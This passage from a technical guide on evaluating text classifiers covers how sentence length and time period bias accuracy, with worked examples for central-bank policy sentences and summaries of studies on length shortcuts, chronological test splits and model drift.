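The simplest test sorts labelled sentences into length bands and compares accuracy between them. The team should choose the bands before seeing results, since moving a boundary can create or hide a gap in accuracy. Reasonable bands for central-bank sentences might be up to 15 tokens, 16–30, 31–60 and more than 60. The team should measure length with the classifier's own tokeniser, because input limits apply to tokens and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than another. Word counts are better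 for comparing models with different tokenisers.

Each length band needs enough sentences to estimate accuracy precisely. If the IMF's 360 held-out sentences were divided equally among four bands, each band would have 90, and an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of more than 9 percentage points.

Calibration also needs checking within each length band. If the average top probability is 0.80 for both short and long sentences, but accuracy is 82% for short sentences and 65% for long ones, a single threshold of 0.7 will accept many more wrong predictions for long sentences.

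A gap in accuracy between length bands doesn't prove that length is the cause. In the following invented example, the classifier correctly labels 90% of neutral sentences and 60% of hawkish ones, whatever their length.

| Band | Share neutral | Share hawkish | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73% | 27% | 0.73 × 90% + 0.27 × 60% | 82% |
| Long | 47% | 53% | 0.47 × 90% + 0.53 × 60% | 74% |

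The 8-point gap comes entirely from the mix of classes. Long sentences are more often hawkish, and the classifier makes more errors on hawkish sentences at any length.

Standardisation removes this effect by giving every band the same mix. If r is the recall for class k in band b, and w is that class's share in a fixed reference mix, the standardised accuracy of the band is

A_b = Σ w_k · r_(k,b)

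With 60% neutral and 40% hawkish sentences as the reference, both bands score 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 78%.

The class mix can also hide a real effect. Suppose 47% of short sentences and 73% of long ones are neutral, and the rest are hawkish. Suppose also that recall is lower on long sentences than on short ones, falling from 90% to 82% for neutral sentences and from 60% to 52% for hawkish ones. Accuracy is 74% in both bands, even though recall drops by 8 points for each class. Standardised accuracy shows the decline, falling from 78% to 70%.

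Topic and document type can confound the comparison in the same way, and so can the period, because central-bank documents have changed in length over the years. Sentence length can also distort comparisons between countries. Silva and colleagues found that English-language documents from low-income economies and from countries with pegged exchange rates have shorter sentences. If the classifier misses hawkish signals more often in long sentences, advanced economies will look less hawkish than they are.

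Adversarial tests by length band need the same limit on changed words in each band and more queries for the longer texts.

### Whether length gives the label away

A baseline that predicts the label from the number of tokens alone shows whether a classifier could use sentence length as a shortcut. In the first invented example, where the bands are equally large, always answering "neutral" is right 60% of the time. Answering "neutral" for short sentences and "hawkish" for long ones is right (73% + 53%) / 2 = 63% of the time. A 3-point gain means that length alone helps little, but a 20-point gain would be a serious warning. The IMF team could run this check on its 840 training sentences, since those written for the data set may differ in length from published ones.

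The baseline can't show whether the classifier uses the shortcut. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* by reversing the pattern. In the Amazon training data, they kept only negative reviews longer than 92 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on these reviews, correctly labelled 100% of test reviews that followed the same pattern and 0% of those that followed the opposite one. The results were the same for Yelp reviews and for question–answer pairs. On a fourth data set, with three labels, accuracy on the reversed pattern was 13.3%.

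If the sentiment classes do not overlap in length, a length rule fits the training data as well as a sentiment rule, so training does not push the model towards sentiment. In real data the classes usually do overlap in length, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne also varied the amount of overlap.

| Overlap in length between classes | Amazon, same pattern | Amazon, reversed | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reversed |
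|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data (about 90%) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The more the classifier relied on length, the higher it scored on a test set with the same pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Three other encoders, including RoBERTa-large, behaved the same way, with no overlap. These models are old, but teams still fine-tune RoBERTa for specialised text.

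Baillargeon and Lamontagne had encountered the problem in insurance while trying to identify very costly claims early. The files for these claims differ in length from those for ordinary claims. If the costly files are longer because paperwork accumulates, a classifier that relies on length will miss a new costly claim while its file is still short, which is when a warning would be most useful. The two researchers expect similar problems in medicine.

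Larger models can learn the shortcut too. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) fine-tuned five language models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on 200 examples each, using the shortest texts from one class and the longest from the other. The models were then less accurate on texts from either class that were close in length to the other class's training examples. They measured accuracy separately for each class in six equally large length bands, so a changing mix of classes can't explain the pattern. The models also learned the bias from 16 examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and on one data set an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough.

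Haroon's results may show a classifier relying on length in real data. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, learned to detect fake news from an Urdu collection in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. On another Urdu collection, where both kinds average 160–170 words, it labelled 99.7% of articles fake. Treating long articles as fake would produce this result, but the collections also differ in their sources and subjects.

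Haroon tried to isolate the effect of length by training and testing a model on the first collection with every article cut to at most 50 words. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, but the result is inconclusive because many real articles are shorter than 50 words, so the cut texts still differ in length between the classes. A better test would cut both collections to the same short length and check whether the model still labels nearly everything fake. The reported macro F1 of 0.005 on the new collection is wrong, because labelling every article fake would give about 0.33. The figure is consistent with the F1 for real articles alone.

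Haroon also attributes part of a failure on English news to length, as fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679. The model processed only the first 256 tokens of each article, so most inputs of both kinds were probably the same length.

### Changing the length on purpose

A controlled test changes the length of a sentence and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. Because each sentence is compared with its own altered version, differences in topic or class mix can't explain the result. The change must preserve the correct label, and whether it does depends on the kind of change.

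| Change | Example | When the correct label survives |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Delete the second half of the sentence | The decisive clause stays, along with any negation or condition attached to it |
| Compress | "Inflation is likely to remain above target for some time" becomes "Inflation will probably stay above target for a while" | The shorter version keeps the direction, the degree of certainty and the time |
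| Pad | Add "as described in the minutes published today" | The addition carries no policy signal and introduces no new topic |
| Join | Connect two neighbouring sentences with "and" | Both have the same label, or the annotation rules say which one prevails |
| Split | Divide a sentence at "but" | Each part makes sense alone, and an annotator gives each its own label |
| Move the decisive clause | Put "the Committee raised rates" at the end instead of the beginning | "Although", "if" and pronouns still refer to the same things |

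Padding is the easiest of these to repeat at several sizes. A team could add 5, 10, 20 and 40 words of neutral text and record the flip rate each time. Putting the same words at the beginning and then at the end separates the effect of length from that of position. Moving the decisive clause also tests position, because it hardly changes the length.

Joining and splitting sentences imitates the errors of sentence-splitting software. If two sentences with different labels are joined, the team should decide in advance what counts as correct. It might accept either label or require a low probability for both. The altered sentences need the same blind check as adversarial rewordings.

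Khan and colleagues ran a cutting test on their fine-tuned version of Laya, using 195 support messages in 12 topics such as refunds and passwords. They compared it with a much simpler classifier that applies logistic regression to counts of words and short character sequences, giving rarer ones more weight. The table shows accuracy for five versions of the messages.

| Version of the text | Fine-tuned Laya | Word-count baseline |
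|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| First half of the words only | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| All capitals | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| 15% of characters edited | 77.4% | 87.7% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 90.8% | 89.2% |

Removing half the words lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 11 points and the baseline's by less than 3. Both models received the same shortened messages, and the baseline still labelled 85.6% of them correctly, so missing evidence can't fully explain the fine-tuned model's larger drop. Khan and colleagues suggest that part of the fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on the style of the language model that wrote the messages.

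The drop is too large to be due to chance, but it is uncertain which classifier does better on the halved messages. Their scores differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if we treat the scores as independent. A language model wrote and labelled all the messages, and the study doesn't report checking whether the labels still fit the halved versions. A team should repeat the test on its own documents before drawing conclusions about its classifier.

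Capital letters lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 16 points but did not change the baseline's, probably because the baseline's software converts text to lower case first. Capitals leave the number of words unchanged but can increase the number of tokens, since many tokenisers break capitalised words into more pieces. Headings in central-bank documents are often in capitals, so a heading fused with a sentence may cause more errors than its length alone would.

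### How much text is enough

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports results at several passage lengths for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which it uses as a comparison model. The RoBERTa's AUC was 0.874 on passages of 25 characters, 0.969 at 100 and 0.999 at 200. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a human one, so guessing would give 0.5.) Each result comes from a separate model trained for that length. The results show how much evidence short passages contain, but they don't measure how well one classifier handles a mixture of lengths. The AUC dipped to 0.926 at 125 characters, which suggests that it varies by several hundredths between training runs.

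*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives a formula for how often a detector recognises machine text of a given length. Solving it for the number of tokens n gives the minimum length:

n ≥ (z_(1−α) · σ₀ + z_(1−β) · σ₁)² / [ρ · (μ₁ − μ₀)²]

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, σ₀ and σ₁ measure their spread, and ρ accounts for correlation between neighbouring tokens. The false-alarm rate is α, the share of machine texts detected is 1 − β, and the z values are the corresponding points on the normal curve. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detection rate of 90%, σ₀ = σ₁ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an average gap of 0.5 requires about 104 tokens. Halving the gap quadruples the length needed, so a gap of 0.25 requires about 416 tokens. Changing the threshold can reduce missed texts only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

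The required length depends on the kind of text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tested passages of 10 to 150 tokens and found that performance usually levelled off after a moderate number of tokens. Fact-based passages needed more because their human and machine versions were more alike.

These results apply only loosely to policy sentences, because a detector combines weak evidence from many tokens, while a policy sentence such as "Rates will rise" can be clear in three words. A minimum sentence length for a central-bank classifier has to be based on that classifier's own accuracy in each length band.

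### Balanced training data

If length predicts the label, the most direct remedy is to balance the lengths of the classes in the training data. Baillargeon and Lamontagne dropped every review outside the range of lengths both classes shared. In the case with 25% overlap, the remaining Amazon reviews were only roughly 70 to 85 tokens long, but accuracy on reviews of all lengths rose from 60.0% to 94.7%. On Yelp it rose from 64.5% to 97.5%.

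Dropping reviews was practical because the original datasets had hundreds of thousands or millions of them. A team with 840 labelled sentences may do better to write or label extra examples of the missing lengths. Dropping examples also can't help when the classes have no sentence lengths in common.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also used RoBERTa to lengthen texts from the short class and shorten those from the long class. With 25% overlap, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.2% on Amazon and from 64.5% to 79.1% on Yelp. But on Yelp with 80% overlap, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 86.6%, so this method can do harm when the original imbalance is mild.

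*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) balances its data by trimming each pair of human and machine texts to the length of the shorter one. This works for authorship because any part of a text has the same author as the whole, but in sentiment classification it risks removing the clause that determines the label.

Schoch and Ji found that they could counter a fine-tuned model's length bias by including 16 examples with the opposite length pattern in the prompt. This is a convenient fix for models that accept prompts, but an encoder like the IMF's does not accept them.

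### Overlapping chunks

If a document exceeds the input limit, the classifier can process it in overlapping chunks. For a 1,000-token document, three chunks of 400 tokens could cover tokens 1–400, 301–700 and 601–1,000. The 100-token overlap gives a clause that is cut off in one chunk a good chance of appearing whole in another.

The team then needs a rule for combining the chunk labels, and this rule can make errors depend on length again. Suppose a filter flags a document if any chunk is labelled spam, and each harmless chunk has an independent 2% chance of being mislabelled. The chance of flagging a harmless document is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% if it has three chunks, but 45% if it has thirty. Averaging the chunks' spam probabilities can instead miss spam that is confined to a few chunks. If one chunk in ten has a spam probability of 0.95 and the others have 0.05, the average is only 0.14.

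The "any chunk" rule, with a stricter threshold for longer documents, suits a search for one forbidden clause in a contract. Averaging across chunks is better for identifying the main topic of a speech. In either case, the relevant measure is the accuracy of the final label on whole documents in each length band.

### Thresholds and abstention for short texts

A classifier can also use a different threshold for each text length or decline to label very short texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested length-specific thresholds on detectors of machine-generated Kazakh text. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of human texts cut to 50 words. Training on texts of matched lengths lowered this to 13.2%. Using a threshold chosen for that length instead lowered it to 1.5%, and the detector still recognised 79.4% of machine texts of the same length. With both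 changes, the false-alarm rate was 1.3% and the detector recognised 67.3%. The threshold accounted for most of the drop in false alarms, and adding matched training seems to have reduced detection.

The direction of the error on short texts isn't predictable, so a team has to measure both false positives and false negatives at each length. For the detector score in *How Short Is Too Short?*, a threshold set on long texts was too cautious for short ones, so the detector missed machine-written texts rather than wrongly flagging human-written ones.

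When a short text is ambiguous, giving the classifier more context may be better than having it return no label. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection*, suggest pooling several short texts before deciding whether a machine wrote them. A central-bank classifier could also take the previous sentence as input, which would show what "they" refers to. The training examples would then need the same format, with the sentence to label clearly marked.

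Abstaining can distort an index even when every remaining label is correct. Suppose a document has 10 hawkish and 10 dovish sentences, so its index is 0. If the classifier abstains on one short hawkish sentence and four short dovish ones, the index becomes (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20. Teams whose classifiers abstain should therefore have people label a sample of the skipped sentences and report an estimate of how many of each class were skipped.

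## Testing on text from later periods

A classifier learns from existing texts and then usually has to label new ones. An ordinary test set doesn't reproduce this, because its sentences are a random sample from the same years as the training sentences. Nearly every test sentence therefore has training sentences from shortly before and after it.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, trained BERT and RoBERTa further on 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches. In *Enhancing Central Bank Communication*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) then fine-tuned the models to label sentences from the Federal Reserve's policy statements as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The labelled set had 1,243 sentences from 1997 to 2010. They fine-tuned on a random 80%, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this 30 times. Their best model averaged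 84% accuracy, compared with 81% for RoBERTa without the extra central-bank text.

Repeating the split reduces the influence of luck, but all 30 splits mix the same 14 years. The 84% indicates how well the model would finish labelling a half-labelled archive from 1997–2010, but it is weak evidence of how well a model trained in 2010 would label the statements of 2011. A random split can estimate that only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In December 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero, and its statements came to rely on bond purchases and promises about future rates. A random split puts such sentences in both the training and test sets. Training on statements up to the end of 2007 and testing on later ones would show how the model handles these sentences when it has seen none in training.

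Central banks also reuse sentences across statements. If a sentence appears almost unchanged in five statements and one copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Any such copies would inflate both BIS scores. The 3-point gap between the models is more reliable than either score alone, although a model that memorises more easily would gain more from the copies.

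### Splitting by date

In a chronological split, every test text is later than every training text. Schlee and colleagues split their Federal Reserve sentences this way. The validation texts should come from between the training and test periods, because settings chosen on a random sample of the training years may favour a model that fits those years too closely.

The result from a single cutoff depends heavily on what happened just afterwards, so a rolling split repeats the test with several cutoffs. A gap split also leaves the text immediately before each test period out of the training data, to match the delay between collecting labels and using the classifier. If economists need four months to label new sentences and the bank needs two more to approve the model, the model's newest training data are six months old on its first day of use. The gap also separates the last training statements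 from the near copies that follow them.

The following plan combines all three ideas.

| Round | Training text | Gap | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2008–2015 | January–June 2016 | July 2016–June 2017 |
| 2 | 2009–2016 | January–June 2017 | July 2017–June 2018 |
| 3 | 2010–2017 | January–June 2018 | July 2018–June 2019 |

The test sentences here are 6 to 18 months newer than the last training sentence, which suits a team that retrains every year. A team that retrains every three years needs test periods that extend further beyond the training data.

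The dates of the texts also need checking. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) uses a collection of research papers dated by their latest update, so a paper submitted in 2009 and revised in 2015 can count as a text from 2015. For central-bank minutes, the publication date is usually better than the meeting date, because nobody outside the bank could have classified the text before it was published. The 480 sentences written for the IMF's training set have no historical date, so including them in the training data for a model "trained on the 1990s" adds present-day language.

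### How far back the training data should go

Each training set in the table covers eight years, and the next set adds a new year and drops the oldest. Keeping all the earlier years instead would give the classifier more examples, but also older ones.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, provide a way to compare the effects of the date and the amount of training data. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from, using data from 36 months. The average macro F1 was 43.2 with 20,000 training comments drawn from all the months, and 45.4 with 20,000 from the same month as the test comments. To match the higher score with mixed months, they would have needed between 40,000 comments (44.7) and 80,000 (46.7).

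But a model used on new comments can only be trained on earlier ones. On the month right after its training data, a single-month model beat the mixed one by only 1.1%, or about half a point. Some of the larger gain within the same month may come from having comments from the same discussion in both the training and test data.

Thomas and colleagues ran a more realistic test in computer security. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, to identify the type of flaw from a description of a software vulnerability. They trained one version on examples from all earlier years and another on the same number of examples from only the latest year. The version trained on the latest year was more accurate on the following year's descriptions for all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples, by an average of 2.6 points.

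This supports spending a fixed labelling budget on recent text, but it doesn't support discarding old labels that a team already has, because both versions had the same number of examples. A team can check whether old labels help a particular classifier by running each round of the rolling test twice, once with them and once without.

### A matrix of training and test periods

A chronological test can show that accuracy is lower on later text, but not why. The classifier may be out of date, or the later sentences may be harder for any classifier. Training one model on each period and testing every model on every period produces a matrix of accuracies that separates the two explanations. The accuracies below are invented.

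| Training period | Tested on 1995–2004 | Tested on 2005–2014 | Tested on 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 84% | 79% | 74% |
| 2005–2014 | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| 2015–2024 | 77% | 79% | 80% |

The model trained on the first period scores 84% there and 74% on the third, a loss of 10 points. A model trained on the third period scores only 80% there, even though its training data are current. If S(a, b) is the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b, the loss divides into two parts:

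S(1, 1) − S(1, 3) = [S(1, 1) − S(3, 3)] + [S(3, 3) − S(1, 3)]

10 = 4 + 6

Of the ten-point drop, four points are due to the later text being harder to classify and six to the training data being out of date. Newer training data could recover only those six points, so retraining would bring the score back to about 80%, not 84%.

With 400 test sentences per period, the margin of error is 3.6 points for the six-point staleness estimate and 5.3 points for the four-point difficulty estimate. The staleness estimate comes from two models tested on the same sentences, so its margin uses the paired formula, assuming exactly one model is correct on 14% of the sentences. The difficulty estimate comes from different sentences. This matrix would therefore be good evidence that the old model is stale but weak evidence that recent sentences are harder. Both margins assume independent sentences, so clustering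 by document would widen them.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on data from different periods. The table uses the same calculation to divide the loss for two of their tasks, in points of macro F1.

| Task | Early model, early text | Early model, late text | Late model, late text | Total loss | Difficulty | Staleness |
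|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the US politician who wrote a tweet (2015 and 2020) | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term (1980–1999 and 2010–2016) | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 10.7 | −4.6 | 15.3 |

For scientific terms, the later text was easier, so a simple chronological test would have shown a loss of about 11 points and understated the effect of outdated training data by a third.

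"Difficulty" here means anything that lowers the score of a current model, including unclear sentences, a different mix of labels and poor training labels in the later period. If annotators agree less often on recent sentences, the labels in both the training set and the test set get worse, and the matrix doesn't show how much each one lowers the score.

If the training and test sentences for the diagonal of the matrix come from the same documents, the diagonal has the same problem as the BIS split. This inflates the current model's score and so exaggerates how outdated the old model is.

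### Equal training sets

The matrix compares periods fairly only if each model is trained on the same number of examples. Suppose the third period had a quarter as many labelled sentences as the first, and its model scored 76% on its own period instead of 80%. The same 10-point loss would appear to be eight points of difficulty and two of staleness, and the team might decide not to retrain.

Training size can matter more than time. In Röttger and Pierrehumbert's study, going from 2,000 to 20,000 mixed comments raised macro F1 by 7.3 points, while using the right month raised it by 2.2. For this reason, Luu and colleagues kept training sets at roughly the same size within each task. The drawback is that the period with the fewest labels limits the training size for every period.

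Training on everything up to a given date belongs in the rolling test because many teams would train a classifier this way in practice. However, it gives later models more data, so it shouldn't be used in a matrix meant to separate staleness from other causes.

Rare labels add another difficulty. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (2022) studies document classifiers with large label sets, where drift and rare labels occur together. It compares training algorithms designed to reduce gaps between groups of people, using them to reduce gaps between labels instead. In a matrix, a label may be missing from a whole period. The IMF's topic of climate change will hardly appear in documents from the 1950s, so a macro F1 that counts the missing class as zero would show a decline that the classifier did not cause. The team should compare periods on the labels they share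 and report new labels separately.

### Constant definitions without hindsight

The label definitions also have to stay the same. If economists labelled the 1990s sentences under one set of rules and the 2020s sentences under another, the matrix will show staleness even if central banks never changed their language. The safest approach is to have the same people label sentences from all periods in one shuffled batch.

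People who label old sentences today know what happened next. An economist who reads a sentence from 2006 about a cooling housing market may label it risk-highlighting because of the crisis that followed, while a reader in 2006 could reasonably have called it neutral. Luu and colleagues warn that labels added long after a text was written may be anachronistic. The labels in the BIS test come from a paper published in 2023, 13 years after the newest statement. They may reflect later events that no classifier in use at the time could have been trained on, though that doesn't make them wrong.

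Classification schemes also change. Thomas and colleagues tested models on US patents from 2006 to 2024, using the patents' current categories. These come from the Cooperative Patent Classification, which only came into use in 2013, so the oldest patents received their labels after they were granted. For the research papers, the team had to restore three category codes that have since been replaced.

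Annotators can take historical context into account while keeping definitions constant. For the IMF classifier, the written definition of "hawkish" can stay the same while each sentence comes with its date, the policy rate and the latest inflation figure from that time. Annotators would then label the sentence as an informed reader on that date would have. Users who want to judge old policy by what economists know today need a second set of labels, and the two sets shouldn't be mixed.

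### An encoder that has already read the test period

Even if a classifier is fine-tuned without labels from the test period, its encoder may already have been trained on text from that period. Suppose a team fine-tunes a classifier on sentences up to 2015 and tests it on sentences from 2018. If the encoder was released in 2024, it was probably trained on a large amount of text from 2018, possibly including the test sentences themselves. A classifier built in 2015 would have been trained on none of this text. The extra training text for the BIS models raises the same problem, since researchers who assemble speeches and papers in the 2020s will usually include many from after 2010.

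Two of the older studies deliberately gave the pretrained model unlabelled text from the test period, and their results suggest how much this exposure matters. Röttger and Pierrehumbert trained BERT further on a million news comments, either from the test month or from all months. After fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled comments from the test month, the version trained further on that month had a macro F1 of 46.1, and the version trained on all months had 46.0. The comments from the test month did teach BERT new names, such as that of the judge Brett Kavanaugh. But people in several of the forums were discussing the same events, so the names didn't help much to tell the forums apart.

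Luu and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on political tweets. Their model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 50.8 on tweets from 2020 if it had first been trained on unlabelled tweets from 2020, and 47.5 if the unlabelled tweets were from 2015. For scientific terms, the difference between training on unlabelled text from late and early papers was only 0.4 points. In both tasks, labels from the test period made a much bigger difference than unlabelled text.

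These results are reassuring about general language from the period, but they don't cover everything that may be in a modern model's training data. Journalists and analysts publish interpretations of every major policy statement, often calling it "hawkish" or "dovish". A model trained on such commentary may have seen something close to the correct label.

The cleanest way to avoid overlap with the encoder's training data is to test on sentences published after those data end. For a model released in 2024, that leaves only the most recent documents, but a few hundred newly labelled sentences from them are more useful than thousands from 2018. The team can also repeat an older chronological test with an encoder from that time. If only the newer encoder does well on the later text, overlap may be the reason, but newer encoders are often better anyway.

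### Why some tasks age faster than others

Luu and colleagues studied eight tasks, each with data covering at least five years. For every test period, they compared models trained on data from different periods and fitted a straight line to the drop in score as the time gap grew. The slope is the number of points lost for each year between the training and test data.

| Task | Loss per year |
|---|---|
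| Party of a politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Newspaper or channel that published an article | 5.46 |
| Main angle of a news article, such as gun control | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The first and fourth tasks both use tweets, so the kind of text can't explain the difference between them. Politicians' tweets reveal their party through the topics and names current at the time. The balance between the parties also reversed, with more than twice as many Republican as Democratic tweets in 2015 and the opposite by 2020. A model that has learned to predict "Republican" when a tweet is unclear will therefore make more errors even if the language stays the same. In contrast, whether a name belongs to a person depends largely on the surrounding grammar, and the words people use to praise a restaurant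 change slowly. Luu and colleagues found that the vocabulary of the reviews hardly changed.

By the same reasoning, the IMF's forward-looking label should age slowly, because it depends on verbs such as "will" and "expects". Topic and sentiment should age faster, because they depend on the names of programmes and on what counts as tight policy. A matrix for each label would test this prediction.

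Most users care about future text, but the IMF classifier also labels documents from the distant past. Luu and colleagues found that performance fell on both earlier and later text. Röttger and Pierrehumbert report that their classifiers generally did better on past comments than on future ones, and the difference was highly significant over all pairs of months. However, their printed results cover only every fourth month, and in 22 of those 36 pairs the classifiers did better on future comments. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text from single years and found that later text was harder to predict than earlier text. That experiment tested word prediction, not classification, so it remains uncertain whether classifiers do worse on earlier or later text.

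### Accurate models that age quickly

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared different kinds of model on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and summaries of research papers from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on all data up to a given date and tested it on every period. They measured decay as the average score on the latest training period minus the average score on later periods.

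| Data and measure | Model | Latest training period | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy | Convolutional networks, which detect local details | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| Portraits, accuracy | Small network with no built-in sense of space | 69.3% | 62.3% |
| Reviews, error in stars squared (lower is better) | Recurrent networks, which read word by word | 0.68 at best | up to 0.82 |
| Reviews, error in stars squared (lower is better) | Networks that ignore word order | about 0.76 | about 0.84 |

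The most accurate models lost the most accuracy on later data. Holzinger and Colletti explain that these models pick up fine details, such as hairstyles or the way people phrase a complaint, and that such details change first. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later.

The steadier model loses less over time, but the averages don't support choosing it. The convolutional networks were almost 17 points more accurate than the small network on later portraits, and the recurrent networks had slightly lower errors on later reviews. A team should choose by the expected score during the period of use, since a classifier that starts out poor has less to lose. The ranking reversed at the longest time gaps, though, which matters to a team that never retrains.

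On research papers, most of the models lost 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC from a starting 97–98. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small loss to pretraining, which had already taught the encoder the vocabulary. Most of the models used RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2005" used an encoder from 14 years later. The result is useful for anyone using that encoder on that archive, but the loss could be larger on papers written after the encoder was pretrained.

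An encoder's stability over time on one task is also a poor predictor of its stability on another. DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay of any model on the reviews but the second largest on the research papers.

Two features of the design limit what the results show about fine-tuned classifiers. Holzinger and Colletti kept the pretrained encoders fixed and trained only small networks on top, while fine-tuning usually changes the encoder too. Their decay measure also combines the effect of an outdated model with the effect of harder text. For the invented matrix above, it gives 82.0 − 76.7 = 5.3 points. Comparing each later score with the current model's score on the same text gives an average drop of 4.0 points, and the other 1.3 points come from the later periods being harder.

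### The latest score or the average

A rolling test produces a series of scores that can be used to predict next year's score. Thomas and colleagues compared ways to do this, using 19 open-weight models and 12 dated data sets that included patents, court decisions and medical papers. They used the scores up to each date to predict the next one. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

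| Prediction | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a neural forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The latest score was about a third better than the average at predicting the next year. If yearly accuracies were 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%, the average would be 83%, although the classifier hasn't been that good for two years. For monthly scores, which jump around more, exponential smoothing did better than the latest score alone. It updates a running forecast F with each new score s:

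F_new = α · s + (1 − α) · F_old

With α = 0.5, the latest score counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Chronos-2 was only slightly more accurate, so a spreadsheet is enough for most teams.

Averages can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On the task of assigning research papers to 172 subject categories, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average past score in all 11 test years, but Qwen3-32B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, performed best in 10 of them.

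Thomas and colleagues gave the 19 models their tasks in a prompt and did not fine-tune them on labelled examples. The changes in score therefore come from the difficulty of the questions and the models' pretraining data, not from outdated task labels. Scores did not always fall on later text. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on questions about more recent news but worse on matching citations in more recent papers. The advice to trust the latest score probably also applies to fine-tuned classifiers, since it only requires neighbouring periods to be similar, but the sizes of the errors may differ.

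### Slow drift and sudden breaks

A classifier's latest score doesn't reliably predict how it will perform when conditions change suddenly. The score can fall by half a point a year for a decade and then by ten points in a month, when a pandemic or a banking crisis leads central banks to discuss new subjects.

To detect a break, a team can compare pairs of periods that are equally far apart. Suppose a model trained on text from 2017 scores one point worse on text from 2019 than a current model does, and a model trained on text from 2018 scores seven points worse on text from 2020. Both models are tested on text two years newer than their training data, so ordinary ageing explains about one point of the second drop and the events of 2020 explain about six. The team should choose the dates of possible breaks from economic history before looking at the scores, because otherwise it can always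 find a date that seems important.

In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) looked for breaks without choosing dates in advance. Guan trained small classifiers on 35 consecutive windows of Reddit posts, labelled by type of misinformation, and on 56 windows of Yelp reviews, with equal numbers of examples in each window. A statistical model then grouped neighbouring windows into phases according to the classifiers' weights. Classifiers scored higher on windows from their own phase than on equally distant windows from other phases, by 2.7 points of macro F1 on Reddit and 0.6 on Yelp.

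The difference is statistically clear but modest. It hardly changed when Guan also adjusted for how common each label was, so a changing mix of labels explains little of it. Without the adjustment for distance, the gap on Reddit was 10.9 points. Cutting the timeline into equal blocks gave a similar gap of 10.4 points. Guan infers that a few large breaks dominate, so any division will catch them. However, slow drift would produce the same pattern, because windows in the same block are also closer together in time, so the adjusted figures are better evidence for breaks.

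Evidence from finance is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, used news articles to predict the next day's share price movements in four economic periods. The squared error of a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was 2.8 in late 2019, 41.0 from January to 23 March 2020, 4.4 in the following months and 5.1 during the rate increases of 2022.

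They trained a new model within each period, so the jump in 2020 doesn't show what happens to a model from 2019. But they split that period chronologically. If the articles were spread evenly, the training data ended around 19 February, when US shares were at their peak, and the test data began around 7 March, in the middle of the crash. The jump could therefore reflect a sudden break within the period, and price movements were also far larger in March. An older type of network had an error of only 3.7 in the same period, which would mean it typically missed daily movements by less than two percentage points during a crash. That is implausibly accurate, so the 2020 figures need to be confirmed. The models also predicted prices rather than labelling text.

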